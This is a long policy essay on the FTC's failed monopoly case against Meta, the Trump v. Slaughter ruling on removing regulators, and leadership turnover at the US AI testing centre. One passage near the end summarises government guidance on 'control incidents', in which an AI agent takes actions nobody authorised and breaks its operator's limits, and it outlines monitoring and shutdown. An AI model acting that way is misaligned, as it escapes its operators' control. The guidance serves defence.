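To prove monopolisation under US law, a plaintiff must show that a company holds monopoly power in a market and gained or kept it by means other than competing on the merits. The FTC argued that Facebook had kept a monopoly by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, before either could become a serious rival. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Judge James Boasberg did not decide whether those purchases were unlawful, because he found that Meta had no monopoly at the time of the trial.

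Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency go to court when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. Boasberg read the present tense strictly, so he required the FTC to prove that Meta had monopoly power in 2025. The agency argued that a past violation should be enough if it was still harming competition. Boasberg replied that such a rule might be sensible, but Congress had not enacted it.

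The FTC defined the market as "personal social networking", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family, and included only Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small app called MeWe. By January 2025, keeping up with friends and family was no longer the main use of Meta's apps. Americans spent 17 percent of their Facebook time and 7 percent of their Instagram time looking at friends' posts. They spent most of the rest on content from strangers, especially short videos chosen by an algorithm, in a format almost identical to TikTok's.

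The FTC answered that Meta had made its apps worse by neglecting friends' posts, which only a monopolist could get away with. Boasberg rejected this argument based on Meta's own experiments. When Facebook raised or lowered the amount of friends' content in some users' feeds by 20 percent, the time they spent on the app hardly changed. When Instagram introduced Reels, its short videos, but withheld them from a control group, users who had Reels spent almost 50 percent more time on the app.

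Boasberg measured market share mainly by time spent, and Meta had about 30 percent with TikTok and YouTube included. He accepted that YouTube's place in the market was debatable, so he also considered the figures without it, which the FTC's own expert put at 54 percent of time spent, 59 percent of monthly users and 62 percent of daily users. The law sets no fixed threshold for a monopoly, but courts in the decisions Boasberg cited mostly looked for a share somewhere between 65 and 80 percent.

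The FTC might have lost even if the trial had been held earlier. According to an exhibit from Meta's side, the company had 58 percent of time spent in 2022 in a market that included TikTok but not YouTube. If its share had been falling since December 2020, when the FTC sued, at the same steady rate as from 2022 to 2025, it would have started at about 60 percent. The true figure was probably higher, because TikTok was growing fast between 2020 and 2022, but it might still have been too low to show monopoly power.

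Delay probably had more effect on whether TikTok counted as a competitor. Boasberg's opinions of 2021 and 2022 did not mention TikTok, and he later accepted that separating apps for friends from other social media "once might have made sense". Much of the evidence against that separation emerged during the case. In the two years to January 2025, the share of time that Americans spent on friends' content fell by almost a quarter on Facebook and by more than a third on Instagram. In January 2025 TikTok was briefly unavailable in the United States, which gave Meta a natural experiment on where TikTok's users went. The FTC tried to confine the evidence to 2023, but Boasberg refused, according to Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, a list of events in the case.

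Meta helped bring about this change by copying TikTok, which made Meta's apps harder to treat as a separate market. The copying does not look like a litigation tactic, since Instagram added Reels in 2020, before the FTC sued, and Boasberg found that the shift to short videos was reducing Meta's short-term revenue because the videos carried fewer advertisements.

He had also doubted the FTC's market definition long before the trial. He questioned the market's boundaries in 2021, warned in 2022 that the agency might face "a tall task", and wrote in 2024 that its claims faced "hard questions". The delay clearly weakened the FTC's case, but there is much less evidence that the agency would have won without it.

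### Where the time went

The ruling came more than thirteen years after the FTC let Facebook buy Instagram. Most of those years passed before the agency sued.

| Stage | Length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| August 2012 to December 2020 | 8 years 4 months | The FTC let the Instagram purchase stand |
| December 2020 to June 2021 | 7 months | Facebook asked for dismissal and the judge granted it |
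| June 2021 to January 2022 | 6 months | The FTC rewrote its complaint and defended it |
| January 2022 to November 2024 | 34 months | The two sides exchanged evidence and each asked to win without a trial |
| November 2024 to April 2025 | 5 months | Preparation for trial |
| April to November 2025 | 7 months | Trial and decision |

The FTC caused the six-month delay after the first dismissal, because its original complaint asserted Facebook's monopoly share without enough supporting facts. The agency, under Simons, had been investigating since 2019 and filed that complaint six weeks before a change of president. The deadline may have hurried the work, but no evidence has emerged that the agency sued before it was ready.

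Once the case was in court, changes in FTC leadership seem to have delayed it very little. Khan had been chair for less than two weeks when Boasberg dismissed the complaint, and the agency filed a new one 52 days later. The new complaint "stayed the course in many respects", according to JD Supra's *Federal Court Doesn't "Like" FTC Claim That Meta Is a Monopolist*, and mainly added support for the claim of monopoly power. The trial opened on schedule in 2025, although Ferguson had been chair for under three months and Trump had removed the two Democratic commissioners the month before.

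The Justice Department sued Google over its search engine in October 2020, seven weeks before the FTC sued Facebook in the same court, and both cases went through the change of president in 2021. The Google case took 35 months to reach trial, while Meta's took 52. Both agencies had turnover at the top, so turnover does not easily explain the 17-month difference. The FTC's failed first complaint accounts for about six of those months. Large monopoly cases are slow even when the first complaint survives. The FTC's case against Amazon, filed in September 2023, will have taken 42 months to reach trial if the trial opens in March 2027 as scheduled, according to dates in the FTC's *Semiannual Federal Court Litigation Status Report* (2026).

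If the Meta case had moved as fast as the Google one, Boasberg would have ruled in about September 2024. By then, Meta's share of a market that included TikTok was probably between 54 and 58 percent, still below the usual range.

The eight-year delay before the suit is harder to explain. The FTC allowed the Instagram purchase under Leibowitz and the WhatsApp purchase under Ramirez, and it challenged neither under Ohlhausen. A more watchful agency might have reexamined the deals sooner. But turnover may have made the suit possible, because a chair who had approved the purchases would have had to disown that decision to challenge them. Washington Legal Foundation, which supports Meta in the appeal, calls the change of mind "regulator's remorse" in *WLF Asks D.C. Circuit to Reject FTC's Implausible Antitrust Accusation Against Meta* (2026).

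More than forty states had also sued Facebook over the same purchases in December 2020, but Boasberg dismissed their claims because they had waited too long. Dechert's *FTC v. Meta Platforms* (2025) explains that no such time limit stops the federal government from seeking an injunction. But changes in the market can still defeat an old claim.

### A case that both parties pursued

If Meta was waiting for a friendlier FTC, it didn't get one. Simons, a Republican, needed the votes of two Democrats to file the suit because the other two Republican commissioners opposed it. Khan, a Democrat, continued it for three and a half years. Ferguson, a Republican, took it to trial, and the FTC appealed after losing. In January 2026, FTC spokesman Joe Simonson told reporters, "Our position has not changed," according to SpaceDaily.

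Zuckerberg tried to settle with the FTC's new leadership. The Wall Street Journal reported that he called Ferguson in March 2025 and offered $450 million, that Meta later raised its offer to about $1 billion, and that Ferguson wanted at least $18 billion. Koenig (2026) noted in *FTC Must 'Scale A Slick Wall' To Revive Meta Suit* that Zuckerberg was also courting President Trump. Around the same time, the SEC sharply reduced its demand in the Twitter case against Musk. The change of administration gave both men an opening, but only Musk got a cheap settlement. The new leaders' willingness to pursue a case evidently mattered more than how new they were.

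### The appeal and the value of delay

The FTC's appeal depends partly on the date at which a court should look for a monopoly. In its opening brief of May 2026, quoted in MLex's *US FTC asks appeals court to restart monopoly case against Meta* (2026), the agency argued that no other court had required it to prove a violation at the time of the decision. It added that Boasberg's reading would leave courts unable to remedy past violations that were still causing harm.

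The Texas Office of the Attorney General (2026) filed a supporting brief for 28 states, led by officials of both parties, and the District of Columbia. The states want judges to decide first whether the company was breaking the law when the government sued, and then choose a remedy that fits the market at the end of the case. They cite the 2001 Microsoft case, in which the same appeals court held that a fast-moving market should affect the remedy, not the finding of a violation.

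The states also warn that Boasberg's rule rewards "delay and gamesmanship". A defendant whose market share is falling benefits from every delay. It could offer fresh data when its share had dropped and resist providing any when its share had risen, or write its internal documents with the trial in mind. The states say companies might do these things, but do not accuse Meta of doing them. Meta's requests to end the case early were ordinary steps, and the FTC made one too.

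Meta did not need to stall under Boasberg's rule, though, because the case was going to take years anyway and the market was moving in Meta's favour. A chief executive whom shareholders cannot remove is well placed to wait out such a case, but so is any company that can afford the lawyers. The FTC would have faced the same problem under any chair.

The two-step approach has a drawback for the FTC as well. If the remedy depends on current conditions, the agency could prove that Meta had a monopoly in 2020 and still fail to win a break-up. The states accept this and say that such a finding would still show other companies what the law forbids.

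The FTC also has to overcome Boasberg's findings about competition from TikTok and YouTube. Appeals courts overturn a trial judge's findings of fact only for clear error, and most of the lawyers and economists Koenig interviewed thought the agency would struggle. Meta stresses in its brief how little of what users see now comes from friends, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026).

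The appeals court had not scheduled oral argument by 27 August 2026, the date of a brief from the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). In early October the FTC again urged the judges to reinstate the case (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026). Kenneth Dintzer, a former Justice Department antitrust lawyer, had told Koenig in January that a decision would take about a year. The losing side could then ask the full appeals court to rehear the case and petition the Supreme Court. If the FTC won, the case would probably return to the district court, and by then Meta would have owned Instagram for at least fourteen years.

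## Fixed terms for regulators after Trump v. Slaughter

Congress designed the FTC so that its members could outlast the president who appointed them. The 1914 law that created the agency gave its five commissioners staggered seven-year terms and allowed no more than three of them to belong to the same party. A president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", a rule known as for-cause protection. The Supreme Court ended that protection by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026, so a president can now dismiss a commissioner over a policy disagreement or for no reason at all.

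### What the seven-year terms achieved

If a commission has n members who serve terms of T years, an average of n/T seats open each year. The FTC has five members with seven-year terms, so an average of 5/7 of a seat opens each year, or about 2.9 seats in a four-year presidential term. A new president who relied only on expiring terms would usually need most of those four years to replace a majority.

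But members often left early, and the law did little to keep the same person in charge. The president chooses which commissioner is chair, and outgoing chairs customarily resign from the commission after a change of president, as Lina Khan did in 2025. This helps explain why FTC chairs lasted only 2.7 years on average, although the law allowed them seven.

The fixed terms made more difference for the other commissioners. Rebecca Slaughter joined the FTC in 2018 and was still a commissioner in March 2025, when President Trump fired her and Alvaro Bedoya. By the time of the ruling, the FTC had two members, both Republicans.

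Custom also protected regulators. Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out in a concurring opinion that the law on the SEC doesn't say commissioners can be removed only for cause, although presidents and courts had long acted as if it did.

### The argument over accountability

Trump told Slaughter in a letter that her continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He did not accuse her of misconduct. She sued and won in the lower courts, which relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case in which the Supreme Court upheld the same clause for the same agency.

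Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, began with the Constitution's grant of "the executive Power" to one president. He reasoned that the president needs subordinates because nobody can carry out all the laws alone, and that voters can hold the president responsible for their actions only if the president can dismiss them. The 1935 decision had avoided this conclusion by treating the FTC as a body that used no executive power. Roberts replied that the agency does executive work when it makes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies for billions of dollars.

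He also doubted that protected officials were ever free of politics. He argued that an agency that does not answer to the president tends to answer to Congress instead. He wrote that when officials use power badly, the people should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire".

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by two colleagues, answered that accountability is one of several constitutional values, which include stability and impartial administration. Congress had wanted the FTC to follow "a continuous policy" regardless of who was president, and had set long terms so that commissioners could build up expertise. Those terms mean little if a president can cut them short, and a president can defeat the limit on party membership by firing every commissioner from the other party. She noted that Congress had been creating such agencies since 1887, and argued that elected politicians should decide how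 to balance responsiveness and continuity.

Sotomayor also wrote that presidents had kept considerable influence over the FTC, whose priorities had clearly shifted under Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden. This supports her argument about accountability, but it weakens her argument about stability because the agency changed course even when its members were protected from removal. The FTC also kept pursuing Meta after Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners, so losing that protection does not necessarily end a long case.

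The clearest change is that the president can now remove a commissioner who disagrees with the White House about a particular company. Until 2025, the commissioner could vote against dropping a case and stay in office. Gorsuch, who joined the majority, warned that a president can now also combine the powers of several agencies against a business that is out of favour. The heads of AI companies therefore have more reason to seek the president's goodwill and less to worry about any one regulator.

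Law firms expect policy to change more from one administration to the next. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) suggests that companies plan for "reduced continuity between presidential administrations", and for delays if dismissals leave an agency with too few members to act. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey’s Executor but Preserves the Fed’s Independence* adds that the justices did not decide what happens to existing rules and consent orders approved by commissioners who were protected from removal. Companies may now challenge some of these rules and orders.

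### Why the Federal Reserve is different

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold for-cause protection for Federal Reserve governors. Trump had tried to fire one of them, Lisa Cook, in August 2025 over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before joining the board. The majority held that he had to give her notice of the evidence and a chance to respond, and let her stay in office while her lawsuit continued.

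The seven governors serve staggered fourteen-year terms, so one term ends every two years. A president who relied on expiring terms would fill two of the seven seats in four years, and would need almost two full presidential terms to choose a majority. A governor who has served a full term cannot be reappointed, so has no need to please whoever is president when it ends. Few governors stay that long. Cook first joined the board to finish the last two years of a term that Janet Yellen had left.

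Roberts based the exception for the Federal Reserve on history. During the Revolutionary War, Congress printed so much money that its currency became almost worthless. To restore confidence, he wrote, Congress had to "tie its own hands" by letting a separate bank issue money. The early Congresses then chartered two national banks that presidents did not control. In his view, the Federal Reserve continues their tradition that "monetary policy should not be subject to political interference".

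Several justices thought the two rulings were hard to reconcile. Sotomayor, who voted to protect Cook, asked in her *Slaughter* dissent why the same reasoning should not cover other agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) reports that Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who voted the other way in both cases, saw "serious tension" between them. An AI regulator could hardly claim the exception, because nothing like it existed in the 1790s.

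The Federal Reserve's protection also has limits. The justices required a serious reason for removal, not just a wish for a "more congenial" governor, but did not decide whether the allegations against Cook were serious enough. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* reports that Trump responded that his administration would take "appropriate action immediately". Congress could also repeal the protection. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) quotes Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who wrote that any such change "must occur through the legislative process".

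### Why a government might tie its own hands

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the standard economic account of this problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). They showed that the best policy to announce can stop being the best one to carry out once people have acted on the announcement, even if everyone is honest and well informed.

One of their examples was inflation, shown here in simplified form. Suppose workers and firms agree on wages based on the inflation rate they expect, e percent, and the government then chooses the actual rate, p percent. If inflation is higher than expected, labour becomes cheaper for a while and employment rises. Let the public's welfare be 4(p − e) − p²/2, where the first term is the gain in employment and the second is the harm from inflation.

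Once wages are set, e is fixed. An extra point of inflation then brings a gain of 4 and a loss of p, so the government does best by choosing 4 percent, whatever people expected.

| Situation | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Public's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government promises zero, and keeps its word | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| People believe the promise, and the government breaks it | 0% | 4% | +8 |
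| People foresee that it will break the promise | 4% | 4% | −8 |
| People foresee a breach, but it keeps the promise | 4% | 0% | −16 |

People soon learn to expect 4 percent, and welfare ends up at −8. Everyone would prefer the first row, but the government can reach it only if people believe its promise, and they have no reason to while the government remains free to choose again.

Kenneth Rogoff's 1985 remedy was to give the decision to someone who dislikes inflation more than the public does. An official who weighs the harm from inflation four times as heavily will choose 1 percent inflation. People expect 1 percent, and the public's welfare, on its own scale, is −0.5. Rogoff did not recommend the strictest official available, because someone who cared only about inflation would let unemployment rise too far after a shock such as a jump in oil prices.

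The remedy depends on the official staying in office. Once people have set wages expecting 1 percent, a president could raise welfare from −0.5 to +4 by firing the official and choosing 4 percent. People would foresee that too, so the power to fire the official can bring welfare back to −8 even if the president never uses it.

### How often countries replace central bank governors

Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) tested whether countries that protect their central bankers have lower inflation. They scored the legal independence of central banks in 72 countries from 1950 to 1989, using features such as the governor's term and the rules on dismissal. To measure independence in practice, they calculated the average number of times a year each country changed its governor. A rate of 0.25 means a new governor every four years. Argentina's rate was close to one.

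Industrial countries whose central banks had more legal independence tended to have lower inflation. In developing countries, legal independence had no clear relationship with inflation, but countries that replaced their central bank governors more often tended to have higher inflation. Cukierman and colleagues concluded that turnover was the better measure of independence in countries where practice often departed from the law.

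The evidence does not show that turnover causes inflation. A government may fire its central bank governor because inflation is already high, and Dreher, Sturm and de Haan (2008) later found, in data on 137 countries, that high inflation made governors more likely to lose their jobs. Political instability could also cause both turnover and inflation. De Haan and Kooi (2000) found a link between the two in developing countries only when they included the countries with very high inflation. A low turnover rate can also be misleading, since a governor who always does what the government wants may stay for decades.

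The finding most relevant to the FTC is that a seven-year legal term did not keep chairs from leaving in under three years. A statutory term is therefore a poor guide to how long a regulator will stay.

### Would long terms suit an AI regulator?

An AI regulator could face a similar problem. Suppose a new model would bring the public $3 billion in benefits and an expected $1 billion in harm. Safety work costing $100 million would prevent the harm, but the company can do it only during training. The regulator announces that it will block any model trained without this work.

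If the company believes the regulator's threat to block the release, it does the work and the public gains $2.9 billion. If it finishes the model without doing the work, blocking the release would give up a net benefit of $2 billion. A regulator who weighs the costs and benefits at that point will allow the release, and a company that expects this has no reason to spend the $100 million on the work. An official who counted harm four times as heavily would block the model, so the company would believe the threat as long as it expected that official to stay.

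A regulator with a short tenure can still get a company to do safety work by threatening to block an unsafe model. The company will do the work if p × V is greater than c, where p is the chance that the regulator blocks an unsafe model, V is the company's profit from releasing it and c is the cost of the work. If V is $1 billion and c is $100 million, any chance above 10 percent is enough.

With a mean tenure of 2.5 years and a constant departure rate, the strict official has a 67 percent chance of still being in office after one year and a 14 percent chance after five. Even if every successor would be lenient, the company would do the $100 million of work whether the project takes one year or five. If the work cost $500 million, the company would do it for a model due in one year but not for a five-year project. Turnover should therefore matter most for expensive safeguards and slow projects,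 and less for cheap tests before the next release.

The comparison with central banking is weak in other ways. Inflation is a published number, so the public can see whether a central bank has met its target. No single figure shows whether an AI regulator has kept the public safe, which makes it harder to tell a principled official from a stubborn or idle one. Kydland and Prescott also assume that the government knows the best policy in advance and is tempted to abandon it, whereas an AI regulator may change its mind because it has learned something.

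For the same reason, long terms can entrench mistakes. An official who began a seven-year term in December 2019, almost three years before ChatGPT appeared, would only now be leaving. A fourteen-year term would run to 2033. If that official had misjudged the technology at the start, for-cause protection would have prevented a president from removing them for it, because misjudgment is neither misconduct nor neglect.

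Long terms can also help an industry keep a friendly regulator in place. For example, William Humphrey, the commissioner in the 1935 case, had close ties to timber companies that had received bad publicity from an FTC investigation, according to sources quoted by Gorsuch. Humphrey called the agency "an instrument of oppression", and President Franklin Roosevelt fired him two years into a seven-year term. Gorsuch observed that the leaders of independent agencies often became "very difficult to dislodge".

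Long terms may carry a greater risk of capture in AI than in central banking, because an AI regulator would deal with the same few companies year after year. Short terms carry a risk of capture too, since an official who expects to need a new job in two years may hesitate to offend a potential employer. Staggered terms on a commission reduce the danger from any one bad appointment, but they also make it slower to replace a bad majority.

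### A regulator in the Commerce Department

Several proposals before Congress in late 2026 would place an AI regulator in the Commerce Department. *Slaughter* changes little for a regulator with a single director, because the Supreme Court had already ruled in 2020 that Congress could not give for-cause protection to the sole head of an agency with substantial executive power. But before *Slaughter*, Congress could still have created a protected commission inside the department, as it did with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission in the Energy Department. Roberts gave the Commerce Department as an example of what Congress could "commandeer" if Slaughter's argument succeeded. A commission that could block AI models or fine their developers would now almost certainly have to answer to the president.

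The regulator's institutional memory would then depend mostly on career officials, whose jobs are less secure than they were. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the ruling may also affect civil servants' protections. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the opinion's broad language could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees. Separately, Gorsuch cited a 2026 rule that moved tens of thousands more posts into a category without the usual civil service protections.

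Congress has other ways to make policy last. It can require Senate approval for more posts, set the procedures an agency must follow before it changes a rule, or require a minimum number of commissioners to be present for a decision. The Congressional Research Service also suggests requiring more than a simple majority, so that the president's party would need a vote from the other side. It warns that such requirements could slow an agency down or stop it from acting.

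Whether a stalled agency would help or hurt AI companies depends on how Congress writes the law. If a company may release a model unless the regulator objects, a commission with too few members to act cannot stop the release. If the company needs approval first, it cannot release the model until the commission has enough members to vote. A president who wanted weaker oversight could fire commissioners and leave their seats empty under the first kind of law, but would have to appoint people willing to approve the models under the second.

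Kydland and Prescott preferred fixed rules to trusting officials, and suggested that Congress might make changes to economic policy rules take effect after two years. A similar delay before anyone could weaken an AI safety requirement would bind each new regulator, however short their tenure. It would also keep an outdated requirement in force for two years, which is a long time in AI.

Congress could also separate testing from enforcement. *Slaughter* left open whether Congress may protect officials who use no executive power from removal, and Roberts wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own work. The president cannot dismiss the head of GAO, Congress's auditor, who serves a fifteen-year term. A body that tested AI models and reported the results to Congress might qualify for similar protection, but it could not order a company to do anything.

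## The US government's AI testing centre

The United States has a centre that tests AI models but has no power over the companies that build them. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. Developers voluntarily let it examine their models, often before release. The centre has changed its name twice since November 2023 and has had a permanent director for only about 15 of the 34 months since the first permanent director started.

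### Three names and two mandates

The Biden administration founded the centre as the AI Safety Institute (AISI). Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, became its first director in February 2024. The institute soon expanded its leadership team, adding Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as head of AI safety, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Under Kelly, the institute signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, and tested models with its British counterpart before their release.

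In June 2025 President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a new mandate. It would stay inside NIST and serve as the AI industry's "primary point of contact" in the government, according to NIST (2025). Lutnick said that earlier officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

The third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), came into use in autumn 2026. "Super intelligence", or SI, is Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the 2025 description of the mandate almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

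Under that mandate, the centre writes voluntary guidelines and tests models for "demonstrable risks", such as help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. It also compares American models with foreign ones and is supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. The last task is odd for a testing body, because it requires the centre to take a side in disputes over whether AI companies need more rules.

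Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that no law sets out these duties. A commerce secretary can therefore change them, or the centre's name, without asking Congress.

### The heads of the centre

| Head | In charge | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | February 2024 to February 2025 | Left soon after the change of president |
| No permanent director | February 2025 to April 2026 | Accounts conflict on who led |
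| Collin Burns | A few days in April 2026 | Removed |
| Chris Fall | April to July 2026 | Resigned |
| Arvind Raman (acting) | Since July 2026 | Also director of NIST |

Kelly, who later joined Anthropic, left about two weeks after Trump took office, which is normal for someone the previous administration had chosen. That month, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people and predicted that this would gut the institute. The prediction was too gloomy, since the centre went on testing models. But the centre does not appear to have had a permanent director for the next fourteen months.

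In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre. Accounts differ on whether he ever took charge. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department chose someone else while Burns was still going through the hiring process. Transformer reports that the White House removed him four days into the job. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that Burns had to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

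Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted unrestricted use of its models, and the defence secretary had declared the company a "supply chain risk". Burns's background was public, so it is strange that the objection came so late. On either account, he held the job too briefly to have performed badly. The episode suggests that a director needs the continuing approval of both the White House and the commerce secretary, and can lose it for having worked at a company in dispute with the government.

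The department's second choice, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned after three months. A Commerce official said Fall's appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios. This is hard to reconcile with the department's April announcement, which called him "the next Director" and did not mention a time limit. The department gave CyberScoop no further details about why he left.

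The department told Axios it expected to name a new director within weeks. More than three months later, there was still no permanent director, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

### Who runs the centre now

Arvind Raman is the centre's acting director. According to NIST (2026), he was dean of engineering at Purdue University before he became director of NIST. He took office at NIST on 30 June and took over the centre within weeks. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes the centre as reporting directly to the NIST director, so Raman reports to himself while also running the rest of NIST.

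He probably does not have the final say. Around April 2026 Lutnick invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to manage the centre jointly, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by the news site The Information. Kratsios directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Cairncross is the national cyber director. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the two men. A White House official blamed problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

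The October report relies on unnamed sources, as does a later one from the Associated Press. In November two former officials told the agency that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. It is not clear whether the three officials have moved, but the two reports are consistent with each other, and there is earlier evidence on the record. In June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican who wanted the centre to resume publishing its results, addressed his letter to Cairncross and Kratsios and only sent copies to Lutnick and others (Budd, 2026).

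Supporters of the arrangement told the Associated Press that being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money, while critics feared that officials would alter or mute findings that the industry disliked. Staff whose real supervisors have no formal authority over them are also poorly placed to object, because no rule defines who may overrule whom.

The president's main adviser on AI changed during the same year. David Sacks, a technology investor, was the White House's first "AI czar", an informal title for the person who coordinates policy. He had given up the role by July 2026, but Transformer still listed him among the people with influence over the president during that summer's arguments over AI, so his dates in office may understate how long he mattered. In October Trump gave the role to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton chaired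 the SEC in 2018, when it settled with Elon Musk, who now heads xAI.

### The halt to publishing

In June 2026 administration officials, including Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing reports on the models it tested, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal article. The pause was to last while the government carried out a new executive order on testing. Officials were increasingly worried that people could misuse advanced models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The centre could still test models for the government's own use.

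There is a reasonable case for keeping some results secret, since a report that explains exactly where a model helps with a weapon could itself be dangerous. Budd objected that published evaluations help outside researchers, and that the centre's public work on Chinese models had warned American businesses about security flaws. An order to withhold only dangerous details would have addressed the risk while keeping these benefits.

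The halt was not complete. A list of the centre's output on NIST's website includes items on GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two models from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai released the first on 16 June, a week after the Journal's article, and the second in August. The Associated Press's statement in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad.

The public had not been learning much about American models from the centre anyway. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The list of its output includes only a handful of evaluations, and most of those dated after its 2025 renaming concern Chinese developers.

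Turnover does not explain the halt well, because Fall was in post when it happened and the order came from officials who outranked him. A director with several years' experience and allies in Congress might have resisted for longer, but Burns's removal two months earlier had shown that the job offered little protection.

### What the staff kept going

The centre's testing agreements continued through every change of leader. On 5 May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match the new mandate. Fall had been director for about two weeks, so other people must have done most of the negotiating, while the centre either had no permanent director or was losing one.

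Under the agreements, developers often hand over versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure what a model can do rather than how often it refuses. Specialists from other agencies can join through the TRAINS Taskforce, and some testing can take place in classified settings. This work takes practice and depends on companies trusting particular people with unreleased products.

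For the centre, the May agreements were closer to a continuation, although Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) presented them as a sharp change from the administration's earlier approach. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with the centre since it was called AISI, and the new agreements added three more companies. Transformer reports that the Commerce Department removed the section of its website describing the agreements later that month, without giving a reason. The testing continued, and at the end of September the centre's careers page still described voluntary partnerships with leading companies.

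The centre also kept publishing technical guidance after Fall left. In October it published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), written with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA). It covers what the agencies call control incidents, in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's limits.

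The guidance sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages. A company should prepare controls and train its staff, monitor for unexpected activity, and, if an agent misbehaves, keep evidence and shut it down. It should then check that its containment works before letting agents resume, and tell the people affected, the government and the public.

The document builds on two NIST cybersecurity publications and links its advice to specific controls in one of them. These publications preserve institutional memory, which helps explain how the centre could produce detailed guidance on a new problem without a permanent director. In November, the centre also asked for comments on a draft about measuring uplift, meaning how much better people perform a task with AI than without it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) gives the public until 22 February 2027 to respond.

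### What the centre lost

The Associated Press reports that staff have left but does not say how many. Christiano was still head of AI safety in July 2026, by which time he had served longer than all the centre's directors combined. At the end of September, though, none of the centre's six teams was hiring. A small group that cannot replace the people who leave will lose expertise even if departures are rare, and moving three senior officials to the White House would leave the testing staff with even less.

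Money is another constraint. The centre receives $10 million a year from Congress. It is also spending half of a $10 million government loan in 2026, which brings its funding for the year to about $15 million, according to Transformer. Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Transformer reports that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the American centre.

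The American testers may have found problems that they reported only in private, particularly if the work was classified. If the British institute did find more, its budget explains the difference at least as well as the turnover at the American centre does. The British institute also had an interim director, appointed in September 2025.

The centre also had little influence on the government's most important decisions about AI models. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable in 2026, and the administration delayed GPT-5.6 before approving it. The centre seems to have tested one of the Anthropic models days before the model went offline. Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities, and he held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among cabinet members, advisers and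 business leaders, none of whom had a legal duty to listen to the centre.

A long-serving director might have had better access to these people, but the centre has lacked authority since its founding, which would have limited anyone in the job. Turnover probably weakened the position further.

### Research on turnover and performance

The best evidence that turnover can damage a public service comes from Brazil. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) compares municipalities where the governing party narrowly lost the mayor's office with those where it narrowly won. Since a few votes decided these elections, the two groups should have been similar in other ways. Comparing all municipalities that changed party with those that didn't would be misleading, because voters may throw out a party when services are already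 getting worse.

New parties replaced more staff, both managers and ordinary employees. Test scores in municipal schools were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower than they would otherwise have been, enough to move the median pupil from the 50th percentile to the 47th or 48th. Scores did not fall in other local schools, so a general shock to the area cannot explain the result. The new mayors could still have changed something else in municipal schools, such as spending.

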